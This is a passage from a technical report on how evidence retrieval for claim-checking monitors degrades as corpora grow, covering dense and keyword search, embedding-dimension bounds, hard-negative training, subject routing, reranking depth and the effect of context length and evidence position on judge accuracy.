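Three texts are needed to show that Acme's founder was born in France. One of them, "Mira founded Acme", shares a name with the claim and will probably rank high. "Alder is a city in France" is harder to find, because the search program can't connect Alder with the claim until it has retrieved the text about Mira's birth. The corpus might then gain profiles of French drilling companies, with sentences such as "Boreal's founder, who was born in Lyon, began making drill bits in 1962". These sentences are closer to the claim in subject and wording than the one about Alder, but they don't help verify the claim. A better network wouldn't help much, because nothing in the claim indicates that Alder is relevant. A second query containing "Alder" would find the sentence easily.

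For false claims, similarity search can retrieve many copies of the claim and miss the evidence against it. Suppose forty websites repeat a rumor, in almost the same words, that Alder's hospital closed in 2019. Those pages would be the claim's nearest neighbors, so a pool of 40 would contain only the rumor. The evidence against it might be a health authority's table of patients admitted in 2021, which mentions Alder once and never mentions closures. An explicit denial would rank higher than the table, since "Alder's hospital did not close" is almost as similar to the claim as the rumor is. For the same reason, the monitor can infer very little from a high similarity score about whether a passage supports or contradicts the claim.

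Sriram, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Learning to Improve Retrieval for Real-world Fact Checking*, describe a real case, the claim that Donald Trump, after testing positive for COVID-19, received a Regeneron treatment developed from fetal tissue. Human annotators had broken the claim into questions, including how Regeneron developed the drug, REGN-COV2. For each question, the retriever had to rank passages from a web search, typically about 500. For the question about the drug's development, the top passage from Contriever, a widely used dense retriever, covered clinical trials and the drug's effect on symptoms. A more useful passage explained that Regeneron's scientists had evaluated antibodies from genetically modified mice and from people. Both passages are about the right drug, but even the more useful one, as quoted in the paper, doesn't mention fetal tissue. The judge therefore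 has to infer that the company used none, and a cautious judge might abstain.

### False positives and vector dimension

Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, gave a simple model of what happens as the index grows. Suppose one of n passages is relevant, and each of the others independently has a probability p of scoring higher. Then

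P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − p)^(n−1).

With p = 1 in a million, this comes to about 10% for an index of 100,000 passages, 63% for a million and almost 100% for ten million. One false positive only moves the evidence from first place to second, and with a pool of 40, the evidence stays in the pool even if 39 false positives rank above it. The expected rank, pN, is therefore a better guide to when the evidence will drop out of the pool.

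The formula applies to any kind of search. In dense retrieval, however, p also depends on d, the number of dimensions in the vectors. If every vector has length 1, each text is a point on a sphere. Let θ be the angle between the query and its relevant passage. Any other passage at a smaller angle from the query is a false positive, and these passages occupy a cap on the sphere's surface. If vectors are spread evenly, p is the cap's share of that surface:

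p = ½ · I_{sin²θ}((d − 1)/2, ½),

where I is the regularized incomplete beta function. For a fixed angle, this share shrinks very fast as d grows. When the cosine of the angle is 0.3, p is about 1 in 3,600 with 128 dimensions and roughly 1 in 10¹⁷ with 768. On that arithmetic, no corpus would ever be too large for 768 dimensions. But the vectors that real networks produce crowd into a narrow cone, where irrelevant passages lie much closer to any query.

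Reimers and Gurevych therefore measured the effect on MS MARCO, a collection of Bing queries and web passages. They began with the 7,433 passages that answer 6,980 of the queries, then added random passages until the index held all 8.8 million. Their dense model was small by current standards. They trained one version using only random wrong passages as negative examples, and another that also used *hard negatives*, which are wrong passages that a word search had ranked highly. The scores below are mean reciprocal rank multiplied by 100. A query scores 1 if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and 0 if it comes below tenth place.

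| Search | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| Dense, 128 dimensions, random negatives | 87.5 | 68.6 | 39.8 | 15.7 |
| Dense, 768 dimensions, random negatives | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| Dense, 128 dimensions, hard negatives | 90.3 | 77.9 | 54.5 | 27.3 |
| Dense, 768 dimensions, hard negatives | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

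The 768-dimension model trained with random negatives beat BM25 by nine points in the smallest index but scored slightly below it in the largest. Using six times as many dimensions never added more than 2.5 points, a smaller effect than the theory suggests. Training with hard negatives added about as much at 10,000 passages but 11 points at 8.8 million, so a test on a small index would have missed most of the benefit.

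Part of this decline is an artifact of MS MARCO's labels, which usually mark only one passage per query as relevant, so a search loses points when it finds another good answer in the larger index. To rule this out, Reimers and Gurevych filled an index with random strings of letters and spaces, which can't answer any query. BM25 never ranked a random string above the right passage, even with 100 million strings, because they hardly ever contain a query's words. The 768-dimension model trained on hard negatives ranked a random string above the right passage for 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings and for 7.0% with 100 million.

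This rise is much slower than the formula predicts for a single value of p. If every query had the p that gives 2.1% at 100,000 strings, nearly every query would have a false positive at 100 million. Evidently a few queries have a very high p, while most have a p close to zero for this kind of noise. More realistic noise causes more errors. DPR, a popular dense retriever of the time, reads a title along with each passage. When the random strings had real Wikipedia titles, DPR ranked a random string above the right passage for 12.1% of questions.

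### Which sets of documents a query can return

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions an index needs if some query is to return every possible combination of documents. Let the index hold n documents as vectors of length 1 in d dimensions. A query, also of length 1, *realizes* a set of k documents with margin γ if each document in the set scores at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. If every possible set of k documents has a query that realizes it, then

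C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d, and therefore d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. Take two different sets, S and T, with queries u_S and u_T. Some document v_i belongs to S but not T, and some document v_j belongs to T but not S. The query u_S scores v_i above v_j by at least 2γ, and u_T scores v_j above v_i by at least 2γ. Adding these gives

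(u_S − u_T) · (v_i − v_j) ≥ 4γ.

Since v_i and v_j have length 1, their difference has length at most 2, so u_S and u_T must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. A ball's volume in d dimensions is proportional to the dth power of its radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the smaller balls can fit.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical of real models, the minimum number of dimensions is as follows.

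| Documents | Sets of 2 | Sets of 10 | Sets of 100 | Sets of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 100 million | 16 | 71 | 617 | 5,217 |
| 10 billion | 19 | 90 | 809 | 7,137 |

Each tenfold increase in the corpus adds about one dimension per document in the set. The monitor that Pavlíček and colleagues tested has a candidate pool of 40 documents. For sets of that size, the formula gives 185 dimensions for a million passages and 300 for a billion. The monitor's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the theorem doesn't rule out any set the monitor needs to retrieve.

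The true requirement is probably higher than this minimum. Weller and colleagues also tried to find the best possible vectors for sets of two documents by adjusting the numbers directly, without any text or language model. The method reached its limit at 99 documents with 18 dimensions, although the theorem's minimum at that size is only about 4, and at 626 documents with 45 dimensions. A cubic curve fitted to the results puts the limit at 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, but both estimates extrapolate far beyond 45 dimensions.

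The theorem guarantees a failure somewhere among all possible sets of relevant documents, but not for any particular query. Hardly any of those sets answer a question that anyone would ask. A single dimension is enough for one query if the relevant documents have the value 1 and all the others have −1. Weller and colleagues say that they can't predict which kinds of combination will fail, and they have no bound for searches that may make some mistakes. A monitor's search can make many mistakes and still succeed, because it only needs three necessary passages to appear anywhere in a pool of 40. The effect of corpus size also depends on the margin. Without a margin, about 2k dimensions are enough for a corpus of any size, provided that the vectors are stored with unlimited precision.

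Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, measured how retrieval performance changes with vector size. They trained 13 models, each at several vector sizes, with sizes across all the models ranging from 32 to 28,672 dimensions. On queries like those in the training data, performance improved with size along a power law, with diminishing gains. On less familiar tasks, the results were less regular, and larger vectors sometimes did worse. Developers therefore can't count on larger vectors to fix search that has become less accurate as the corpus has grown.

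### A simple test that dense retrieval fails

Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT around the theorem. Each of its 50,000 documents lists what one invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every query has two right answers, and all the answers come from the same 46 people, paired in nearly every possible way. This pairing should make the test hard for a vector of fixed size. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents. The table gives recall for each version.

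| Search | 50,000 documents, first 100 results | 46 documents, first 20 results |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6% | 100% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, several vectors per document | 54.8% | 99.1% |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 18.9% | 97.7% |
| Gemini embeddings, 3,072 dimensions | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3 embeddings, 4,096 dimensions | 4.8% | 73.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic, 1,024 dimensions | 3.3% | 76.0% |

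Picking 20 of the 46 documents at random would give a recall of 43%, so some of these models did only moderately better than chance on very simple queries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given all 46 documents.

The theorem can't explain the failures on the small version. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for 46 documents, and these models have a thousand or more. Training a model on similar questions raised its recall at 10 only to 2.8%, so unfamiliar material isn't the main problem either. One possible cause is that a single vector doesn't keep dozens of unrelated likes distinct. If so, monitors are most at risk when their passages are long and contain many separate facts.

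BM25's success depends on exact wording. When the team replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's fell by 39%. Scores on standard tests don't reliably predict scores on LIMIT. Of the six single-vector models that Weller and colleagues compared, Qwen3 scored highest on BEIR, a widely used set of retrieval tests, but second lowest on LIMIT.

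### Keeping the queries fixed while the corpus grows

*When More Documents Hurt RAG* came out of work on a chatbot for the Wyoming Department of Transportation. In its growth experiment, described earlier, precision at 10 fell from .76 to .28 on a fixed set of 32 queries, and recall of the documents containing the answers fell from .975 to .750.

The fall in recall is the smaller of the two but the more serious for a monitor, because a judge can often settle a claim with one good passage among nine poor ones but can't use evidence that wasn't retrieved. By the end, about a quarter of the answer-bearing documents had no passage in the first ten results. Some of them would probably still have been in a pool of 40. But the experiment counted any passage from the right document as relevant, whether or not it contained the answer, so these figures may understate how often the evidence was missing.

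Many of the distractors in such a corpus closely resemble the evidence. One of the queries the chatbot had failed on was about the 2020 construction manual, which competes with a larger body of text from 2021. Document counts also don't show how much of the index a few long documents can take up. Crash reports made up 2% of Wyoming's documents but 35% of its passages.

The team then looked at seven state transport departments and found that passages in smaller categories had more of their nearest neighbors in other categories (the rank correlation between a category's size and this leakage was −0.62). Some leakage is unavoidable. Even if neighbors were random, most would come from the large categories, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the vectors are at fault.

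The rate of decline depends heavily on the model that makes the vectors. *FORMBENCH* (Venugopal, Olivetti and Welch, 2026) uses patents for products such as coatings, cosmetics and foods. A language model wrote 55,352 questions, each answered by a particular passage. The team searched for those passages among about 23,000 random distractors, then repeated the search as the number of distractors rose to 749,000. The score is 1 if the right passage comes first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth.

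| Model | 23,000 distractors | 749,000 distractors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage-3.5 | 0.341 | 0.063 | −82% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.497 | 0.235 | −53% |
| Qwen3 | 0.518 | 0.285 | −45% |
| Nomic, trained on these patents | 0.718 | 0.462 | −36% |
| Qwen3, trained on these patents | 0.746 | 0.512 | −31% |

In the small index, OpenAI's model scored almost the same as untrained Qwen3, and another commercial model, Voyage-4-large, scored slightly higher than it at 0.538. Comparing the models at that size would not have shown a developer how differently they would decline as the index grew.

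The kind of distractor mattered even more than the number. Venugopal and colleagues built two corpora of about a million passages each, one filled with random patents and the other with patents from the same branches of chemistry as the answers. OpenAI's model scored 0.213 on the random corpus and 0.009 on the related one, while BM25 fell from 0.467 to 0.375 and the trained Qwen3 from 0.484 to 0.409. The similarity scores suggest that OpenAI's model could hardly tell apart passages on the same subject, although it was the best of ten at sorting patents into broad classes. On the related corpus, it gave its first result a cosine only about 0.10 higher than its hundredth, compared with a gap of 0.18 to 0.21 for the trained models.

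These scores probably understate how well retrieval would work for a monitor. The related corpus includes the rest of each answer's patent, and the scoring gives no credit for another passage from that patent that answers the question equally well. BM25 also benefits because a model wrote the questions with access to the answers. When another model reworded the questions, BM25's score fell by 77%, compared with 43% to 52% for six of the dense models, although the team has not yet checked that the reworded questions kept their meaning. The ranking of the dense models on the original questions is therefore more reliable than the gap between their scores and BM25's.

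### Combining word search and vector search

Sparse and dense retrieval tend to fail on different passages, which is the reason to run both and merge the results. BM25 is good at matching exact names and ignores gibberish, while dense retrieval can match "glasses" to "spectacles". Merging helps less with the examples at the start of this section, because copies of a rumor match the claim in both words and meaning, while the sentence about Alder matches it in neither.

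There is little direct evidence from a growing corpus. Wyoming's chatbot was already using hybrid search when its developers noticed the problem. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* reports a later comparison on 200 queries, in which adding BM25 to dense retrieval changed precision at 10 from .77 to .75 and the share of correct answers from 25.5% to 27.0%. Neither change was statistically significant.

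How much keyword search adds also depends on the type of document. *TARGET* (Ji, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) tested searches for tables, which are often the best evidence for a claim about numbers. On a set of Wikipedia tables without descriptive titles, the keyword method BM25 had a recall at 10 of 8%, compared with 74% for dense retrieval. Dense retrieval got worse as the team added other tables, and the decline became more noticeable beyond 10,000.

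### Training on hard negatives

Dense retrievers usually learn by reducing a loss such as the one that Reimers and Gurevych used:

L = −log [ exp(τ·s(q, x⁺)) / Σᵢ exp(τ·s(q, xᵢ)) ].

Here s is the cosine similarity between a query q and a passage, x⁺ is the right passage, and τ is a constant, set to 20 in their model. The sum covers x⁺ and the wrong passages in the same training batch. A wrong passage that scores 0.5 below the right one adds only e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, as much to the sum as the right one does, so the network learns almost nothing from it. One that scores 0.05 below adds e⁻¹, or 37%, as much. Random passages soon become too easy for the network to learn from. Hard negatives, the kind of passage that ranks above the evidence in a large index, keep the loss high until the network can distinguish them from the right passage.

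On MS MARCO, this training had its largest effect in the larger indexes, as the earlier table shows. On the related patents, it raised Qwen3's score from 0.232 to 0.409, above BM25. Sriram and colleagues trained Contriever to reorder web passages for fact-checking, and the accuracy of the final verdicts improved by 6%. Few other results measure how such training affects verdicts, though this one comes from only 200 examples.

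Little of the benefit carries over to other collections. Venugopal and colleagues trained Qwen3 on 44,413 questions from the same patent benchmark, and the trained Qwen3 improved only from 0.820 to 0.829 on a separate collection of chemistry papers. A monitor would therefore need training questions from its own subject, and its operators would have to recompute the vector of every passage each time they retrained the network.

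Hard negatives are also difficult to label, because a passage that resembles the answer is sometimes a correct answer itself. Sriram and colleagues found that many of their automatically chosen negatives were relevant. Training on those teaches the network to give relevant evidence low similarity scores. They had GPT-4 judge which passages were relevant and added those to the positive examples, which worked better than relying on the passages human annotators had chosen.

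Developers can also change the text that the vectors represent. In *M-RAG* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a description of about 20 tokens for each piece of information in a document. The search compares the query with these descriptions and returns the fuller text behind the best matches. In a test on questions about long stories, the index grew from the one right document to the full collection. Answers kept 89% of their original score with this method and 55% with ordinary 128-token passages. This fits the idea that long, mixed passages make poor vectors. However, both methods scored low from the start (0.15 and 0.13 out of 1). The search can also still miss an answer if its description is too general.

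### Restricting the search by subject

If distractors come mostly from other parts of the corpus, a monitor could search only the relevant part. In *hard restriction*, a program called a router assigns each query to one category, and the search covers only that category. In *soft restriction*, the router picks the few categories whose average vectors are closest to the query, searches both those categories and the whole corpus, and merges the result lists by reciprocal-rank fusion. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* compares both methods with an ordinary search of the whole corpus. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

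| Test collection | Whole corpus | Hard restriction | Soft restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming transport documents | 31.5 | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| Composite-9, a mixture of nine sources | 78.2 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| MultiHop-RAG, questions that need several documents | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions by subject | 51.4 | 44.4 | 51.4 |

Hard restriction lost 21.8 points on Composite-9 because the router, a small language model, identified the right source only 33% of the time. The queries there never name their source, and a wrong choice removes the evidence before the search begins. Hard restriction therefore multiplies P(in pool) by the probability that the router is right, in exchange for fewer distractors when it is. On MMLU-Pro, there was nothing to gain from restriction because the subject categories didn't help the search.

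Soft restriction never lowered correctness significantly, and it raised correctness by 4.5 points on Composite-9. The risk is limited because the merge always includes the whole-corpus list, so evidence that an ordinary search would find stays among the candidates even if the router is wrong. That evidence can still drop in the ranking. Under the fusion formula described earlier, a passage at rank 0 in the whole-corpus list and absent from the others scores 1/60, or 0.017. A distractor at rank 20 in both that list and a wrongly chosen category scores 2/80, or 0.025, and so ranks higher. This seems to have happened only a little on Composite-9, since 62% of passages came from the right source with soft restriction, compared with 65% with no restriction and 50% with hard restriction.

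The study also measured *faithfulness*, the share of answers in which the retrieved passages support every claim. This matters for a monitor because its purpose is to catch unsupported claims, which a benchmark can overlook. Soft restriction lowered faithfulness from .77 to .69 on Composite-9 and from .38 to .31 on MMLU-Pro, even though at least as many of its answers were correct.

Better routing makes restriction less risky. On Wyoming's queries, a router trained on labeled examples chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 47% for a list of keywords. An organization without categories can create them by clustering its document vectors, and a router for such clusters was nearly as accurate as one for hand-made categories (75% against 79%). But even a perfect router can miss evidence when a claim needs several passages. The texts about Acme's founder might be in a company register,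 a collection of biographies and a gazetteer, and searching any single category would leave out two of them.

### Why better precision did not bring better answers

On Wyoming's production system, a router that picked one category to search raised precision at 10 from .77 to .85, but the share of correct answers was essentially unchanged (25.5% before, 24.1% after). This is largely because the comparison counted any passage from the right category as relevant, so restricting the search to that category raises precision almost automatically. A question about bridge design no longer retrieves crash reports, but the passages that replace them may be other pages about bridges that don't answer it either.

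Restriction helped more where large categories had been crowding out small ones. In one version of the system, the gain in correct answers shrank by about 22 percentage points for each tenfold increase in category size. In the production version, it shrank by 16 points, which was not statistically significant. An average over all queries hides this pattern because restriction can improve little on queries about large categories.

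The team also tried a more elaborate system, in which one model could search each category separately over up to five rounds before answering. Precision rose to .86, but faithfulness fell from .61 to .35. The team separately tested several possible causes, including poor routing, the type of retriever, the answer format and near-duplicate passages, but none explained the drop. Putting all the retrieved passages into a single call to the model didn't restore faithfulness either. The best remaining explanation, reached only by elimination, is that the model makes unsupported statements when it has to combine evidence from several sources. If that is right, a judge may have similar trouble with a claim that needs several passages, even when the search has found them all.

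The size of the drop is uncertain. A person who rated 78 answers blind also found the elaborate system less faithful, but by .17 (.41 against .58), where the automatic judge had found a gap of .56. The judge's ratings of individual answers hardly agreed with the person's.

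## Reranking, passage count and context length

When new documents push a piece of evidence from rank 6 to rank 35, the monitor can still recover it by giving the reranker a longer list of candidates or by showing the judge more passages. Both take more time and money, and past a certain point both can make verdicts worse. In *VikingRAG* (2026), the baseline systems used more tokens per question, took longer, and answered less accurately as a store of Wikipedia documents grew to only 991.

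### How a reranker scores a passage

Most rerankers are *cross-encoders*. A cross-encoder takes the claim and one passage as a single text, so every word of the claim can affect how the network processes every word of the passage, and it outputs a relevance score. A passage's vector can be computed in advance, but this score depends on both texts, so the reranker has to run after the claim arrives, once for each passage. Checking an answer with 30 claims takes 1,200 runs if each claim has a pool of 40 passages, and 12,000 if each has a pool of 400.

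A table of patients admitted to Alder's hospital in 2021 is evidence against the claim that the hospital closed in 2019. A dense retriever encodes the table as a vector without access to the claim, whereas a cross-encoder reads the two together and can compare the dates. Whether it does depends on its training, which usually rewards relevance to a search query rather than value as evidence. A cross-encoder also scores each passage separately, so it can't use the passage about Mira's birth to recognize that "Alder is a city in France" matters to the claim about Acme's founder.

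*Listwise* reranking might do better there. A general language model reads several passages in one prompt and puts them in order. If the list is long, a program moves a window of typically 20 passages up from the bottom, 10 at a time. With 50 candidates, the model first orders numbers 31 to 50, then 21 to 40, then 11 to 30, then 1 to 20, so a passage from the bottom can reach the top in four calls. Because the windows overlap, each passage goes through the model about 1.6 times on average, as *Rerank Before You Reason* (2026) points out.

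### Reranking more candidates

A reranker is more accurate than the first search, but giving it too many candidates can make the results worse. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) tested five cross-encoders with three first-stage searches on eight collections, raising the number of candidates from 10 to 5,000. With up to about 100 candidates, reranking usually improved recall at 10. Beyond 100, recall fell, and with thousands of candidates many rerankers did worse than the dense search that had supplied the list.

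Some of the reranker's errors are strange. One claim in SciFact, the collection of scientific claims, is that many human proteins can be modified at lysine residues via acetylation. The dense search ranked a paper on this topic second, but the reranker moved it to 40th. The reranker also moved a comment on DNA bridges in dividing cells up to sixth, although the dense search had ranked it below 3,300 other texts. Reranking is supposed to rescue relevant evidence, but here it would have removed the right paper from a packet of eight. For another claim, the reranker placed a text describing a dishwashing apparatus above the right paper.

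Jacob and colleagues suspect that rerankers do worse on larger pools because of how they are trained. One published recipe used 16,384 random wrong passages to train an embedding model but only four to train the matching reranker, because each pair takes much more computation to process. A reranker that has mostly seen near-misses from the top of a search may give unpredictable scores to text from much further down. A larger pool also gives more irrelevant passages a chance to outrank the evidence, just as a larger corpus does. If a reranker wrongly scores one irrelevant passage in 100 above the evidence, an average of 0.4 such passages will rank ahead of the evidence in a pool of 40, and ten in a pool of 1,000, which is more than the packet holds.

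The steepest version of this result may not hold generally. Reranking BM25 candidates from company documents gave better results as the list grew, although dense search alone was nearly twice as good as BM25 there. With up to 1,000 candidates, a listwise reranker built on GPT-4o mini held up much better than the cross-encoders. At 1,000, however, it failed to return a usable ordering in about 10% of calls on the worst-affected collections and up to 19% on one, mostly when it found nothing relevant in the window. The abstract of the paper's 2025 revision describes effectiveness as declining gradually, whereas the original described recall as falling precipitously.

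Later tests with ordinary rerankers mostly find that quality levels off at a depth that depends on the first search. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, had a language model grade the results of 1,000 Bing queries, then looked for the smallest depth at which each query reached its best score. The average was about 20 with a strong first search and in the hundreds with BM25. Queries varied widely, and some kept improving with depth while others ended up worse than before any reranking. For a system that matches scientific claims on social media to the papers behind them, *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports little difference between depths of 20 and 100, with 50 slightly ahead. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) also settled on 50 and found that candidates from 100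 to 300 added more noise than relevance. In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026), going from 50 to 100 brought in eight more known relevant pairs and doubled the reranking work, but changed quality too little to measure.

A stronger reranker benefits from more candidates before its gains level off. In *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026), a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before it answers reranked between 10 and 100 candidates for difficult queries. Its NDCG@10, a score that rewards relevant results near the top of the first ten, rose from 33 to 40 and was still rising at 100 candidates. An operator whose corpus has grown can therefore gain some recall by reranking more candidates, but will probably also need a better reranker.

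The monitor could choose the reranking depth separately for each claim. Huo and colleagues found that using the best depth for each query would improve results by more than 7% while reranking a fifth as many candidates. That is an upper limit, because it picks each depth after seeing the scores. Most of eleven standard predictors of query difficulty saved little. The one that saved most without loss cut the average depth from 1,000 to 511. Grading the first ten results with a language model cut it to 331, but that requires running a language model before the reranker. Tran (2026), in *Margin-Gated Cascade Reranking*, tested a less compute-intensive method on SciFact and other collections. A small reranker scored 50 candidates, and a strong one reordered only those above the first large gap in the scores. This used 14 to 17 times fewer calls to the strong reranker, but it lost accuracy on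 the collection where strong reranking helped most. Tran concludes that such gaps are too weak a signal.

Long documents raise a separate problem, because a reranker may receive only the start of each one. On long German documents found by BM25, *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) reports an NDCG@10 of 0.564 before reranking. Voyage Rerank 3 lowered it to 0.430 when it received only the first 1,024 tokens of each document, and raised it to 0.663 when it received 8,192. A monitor that indexes short passages avoids this problem. Another remedy is to select the promising blocks of each document before reranking. In *EviRerank* (2024), this cut the time to rerank 100 long documents from 51 seconds to between 9 and 12, and raised the ranking score from 0.701 to about 0.743. Keeping only the beginning of each document gave 0.692.

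### The hard token limit

The next choice after reranking is how many passages to show the judge. The upper limit is the judge's context window, the most text it can take in at once. For models released in early 2026, *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) lists windows from 256,000 to a million tokens. Pavlíček and colleagues' monitor uses a packet of 16,000 characters, or about 4,000 tokens of English. All 40 candidates would fit many times over in any of these models' context windows.

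In practice, the main limit on context length is usually one the operator sets to control cost. If passages average 400 tokens, checking an answer with 30 claims takes about 96,000 tokens of evidence at eight passages per claim and 480,000 at forty. Very long prompts can also cost more per token. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that Google and OpenAI charged higher rates above 200,000 and 272,000 tokens respectively, while Anthropic had dropped its surcharge. Epoch AI found that response times grew faster than prompt length for the GPT models it tested, and almost in proportion to it for Claude Sonnet.

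The program that fits the selected text into a token budget can also discard evidence. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), the selection step picked text containing the answer for 221 of 250 questions, but the packing step dropped that text before it reached the model in 118 of those 221 cases. A repaired packer kept it in all 221 cases with a budget of 8,000 tokens and in 218 with 4,000, so most of the loss came from the packing rather than the size of the budget. The check only looked for the answer's characters in the text, and a stricter version that matched whole words found a slightly higher loss.

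### Length without distraction

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) measured how verdicts change when the judge receives the evidence along with a lot of other text. The test set had 4,000 claims from HOVER, which need evidence from several Wikipedia articles, 4,000 from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER, and 907 from ClimateFEVER, which are real claims about the climate. The judges were five open models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion). Each had to answer "supports" or "refutes" and could not abstain.

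Every judge first saw the claims alone, then the claims with only the correct evidence. The team then inserted the evidence, as one block, into filler text from Wikipedia's article on the llama, so that the context came to 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. At each length they placed the block at eleven depths, from the beginning (0%) to the end (100%) in steps of 10%, which gave 44 combinations for each judge.

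The team used an article about llamas as filler because nobody could mistake it for evidence on a climate claim. If they had used the passages that a search ranks ninth to fortieth, a fall in accuracy might have come from the amount of text or from misleading content, with no way to tell which. Neutral filler almost entirely removes the second cause, so the test underestimates the harm in a real monitor, where the extra passages are mostly about the claim's own subject and their content also lowers accuracy.

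Accuracy generally fell as the context grew. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct on FEVEROUS. The last two columns show the best and worst results among the four context lengths.

| Judge | Claim alone | Claim and evidence | Evidence at the start of the filler | Evidence halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62 | 76 | 70 to 56 | 53 to 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62 | 82 | 75 to 69 | 63 to 52 |
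| Qwen3 8B | 61 | 81 | 80 to 79 | 69 to 55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64 | 82 | 84 to 80 | 83 to 76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62 | 82 | 84 to 83 | 83 to 71 |

When the evidence was halfway through the context, each of the three small judges did worse at one or more context lengths than it did with no evidence, while the two large judges did better than their no-evidence level at every length.

The decline was not always steady. Both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at 8,192. On FEVEROUS, with the evidence halfway through the context, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 55% at 4,096 tokens and 69% at 16,384, its best length. A developer who tested it at only two lengths could have predicted a collapse (from 2,048 and 4,096 tokens) or concluded that longer is better (from 4,096 and 16,384). Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that the models' attention patterns or training lengths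 may explain the dip, but they did not test either idea.

The oddest results were on ClimateFEVER, where all five judges scored lower at every length with the evidence 80% of the way through the filler than they had on the claim alone. Qwen3 8B fell from 79% to between 33% and 47%. Random guessing between two verdicts would score about 50%, so the judge can't simply have ignored the evidence and guessed. The published figures imply that only a little over a quarter of these claims are labeled "supports", so a judge that gave that answer nearly every time would be right about that often. If this is what happened, the filler produced false passes, the worst kind of error for a monitor. But the team reports only accuracy for these runs, and unusable replies might have caused some of the drop.

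A short evidence packet does not guarantee a correct verdict when a claim needs several passages. On HOVER, the five judges got only 61% to 65% of claims right, even with perfect evidence and no filler.

Irrelevant text, such as text about llamas, might hurt a model's performance simply because the model has to process it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested padding without such text in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, coding and general knowledge, and inserted the padding between the facts and the question. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite each problem word for word, to check that they could still find the facts. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy on these problems was 24% lower than without padding.

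That test used essays as padding. When the team used blank spaces instead, accuracy still dropped by at least 7% for both small open models in the study. Finally, they masked the padding so that the models attended only to the facts and the question, and the only difference from the short version was the distance between them. At 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 20 to 50 percentage points depending on the task, and Mistral 7B's by 8 to 34. Since the models had no extra content to process, the drop probably came from the positions of the facts and the question. Du and colleagues connect it to an explanation from earlier work, that some distances between words are much rarer than others in training.

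The larger commercial models of the time were less affected. With blank padding, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 gained on arithmetic but lost up to 11 points on coding. So the size of the effect in small open models doesn't apply to a monitor with a strong judge.

Du and colleagues tested a remedy that takes little extra compute. The model first copies out the relevant facts, then solves the problem in a fresh prompt containing only those facts. On arithmetic problems accompanied by about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o, which had much less room to improve, gained up to 4 points on a test of questions over many documents. A judge could likewise quote the sentences that bear on a claim, then base its verdict on the quotations. But the copying has to be accurate, or evidence will be lost at this step too.

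The number of documents matters apart from their total length. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) kept context length and the position of the relevant information fixed, and found that models still had more trouble when the context held more documents. Shortening passages to fit more of them into a packet can therefore also hurt performance.

### The position of the evidence

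In 2024 Liu and colleagues found that language models answered questions best when the relevant text was near the beginning or end of the prompt, a pattern they called "lost in the middle". Bernardelle and colleagues found the same pattern in fact-checking, where the position of the evidence could matter more than context length. On FEVEROUS, Qwen3 8B scored 79% to 80% at every context length when the evidence came first, but no more than 69% when it came halfway through the prompt.

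The position of the facts doesn't fully explain why accuracy falls as the context gets longer. When Du and colleagues put the blank padding before the facts, so that the facts and question were next to each other at the end, accuracy still dropped by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

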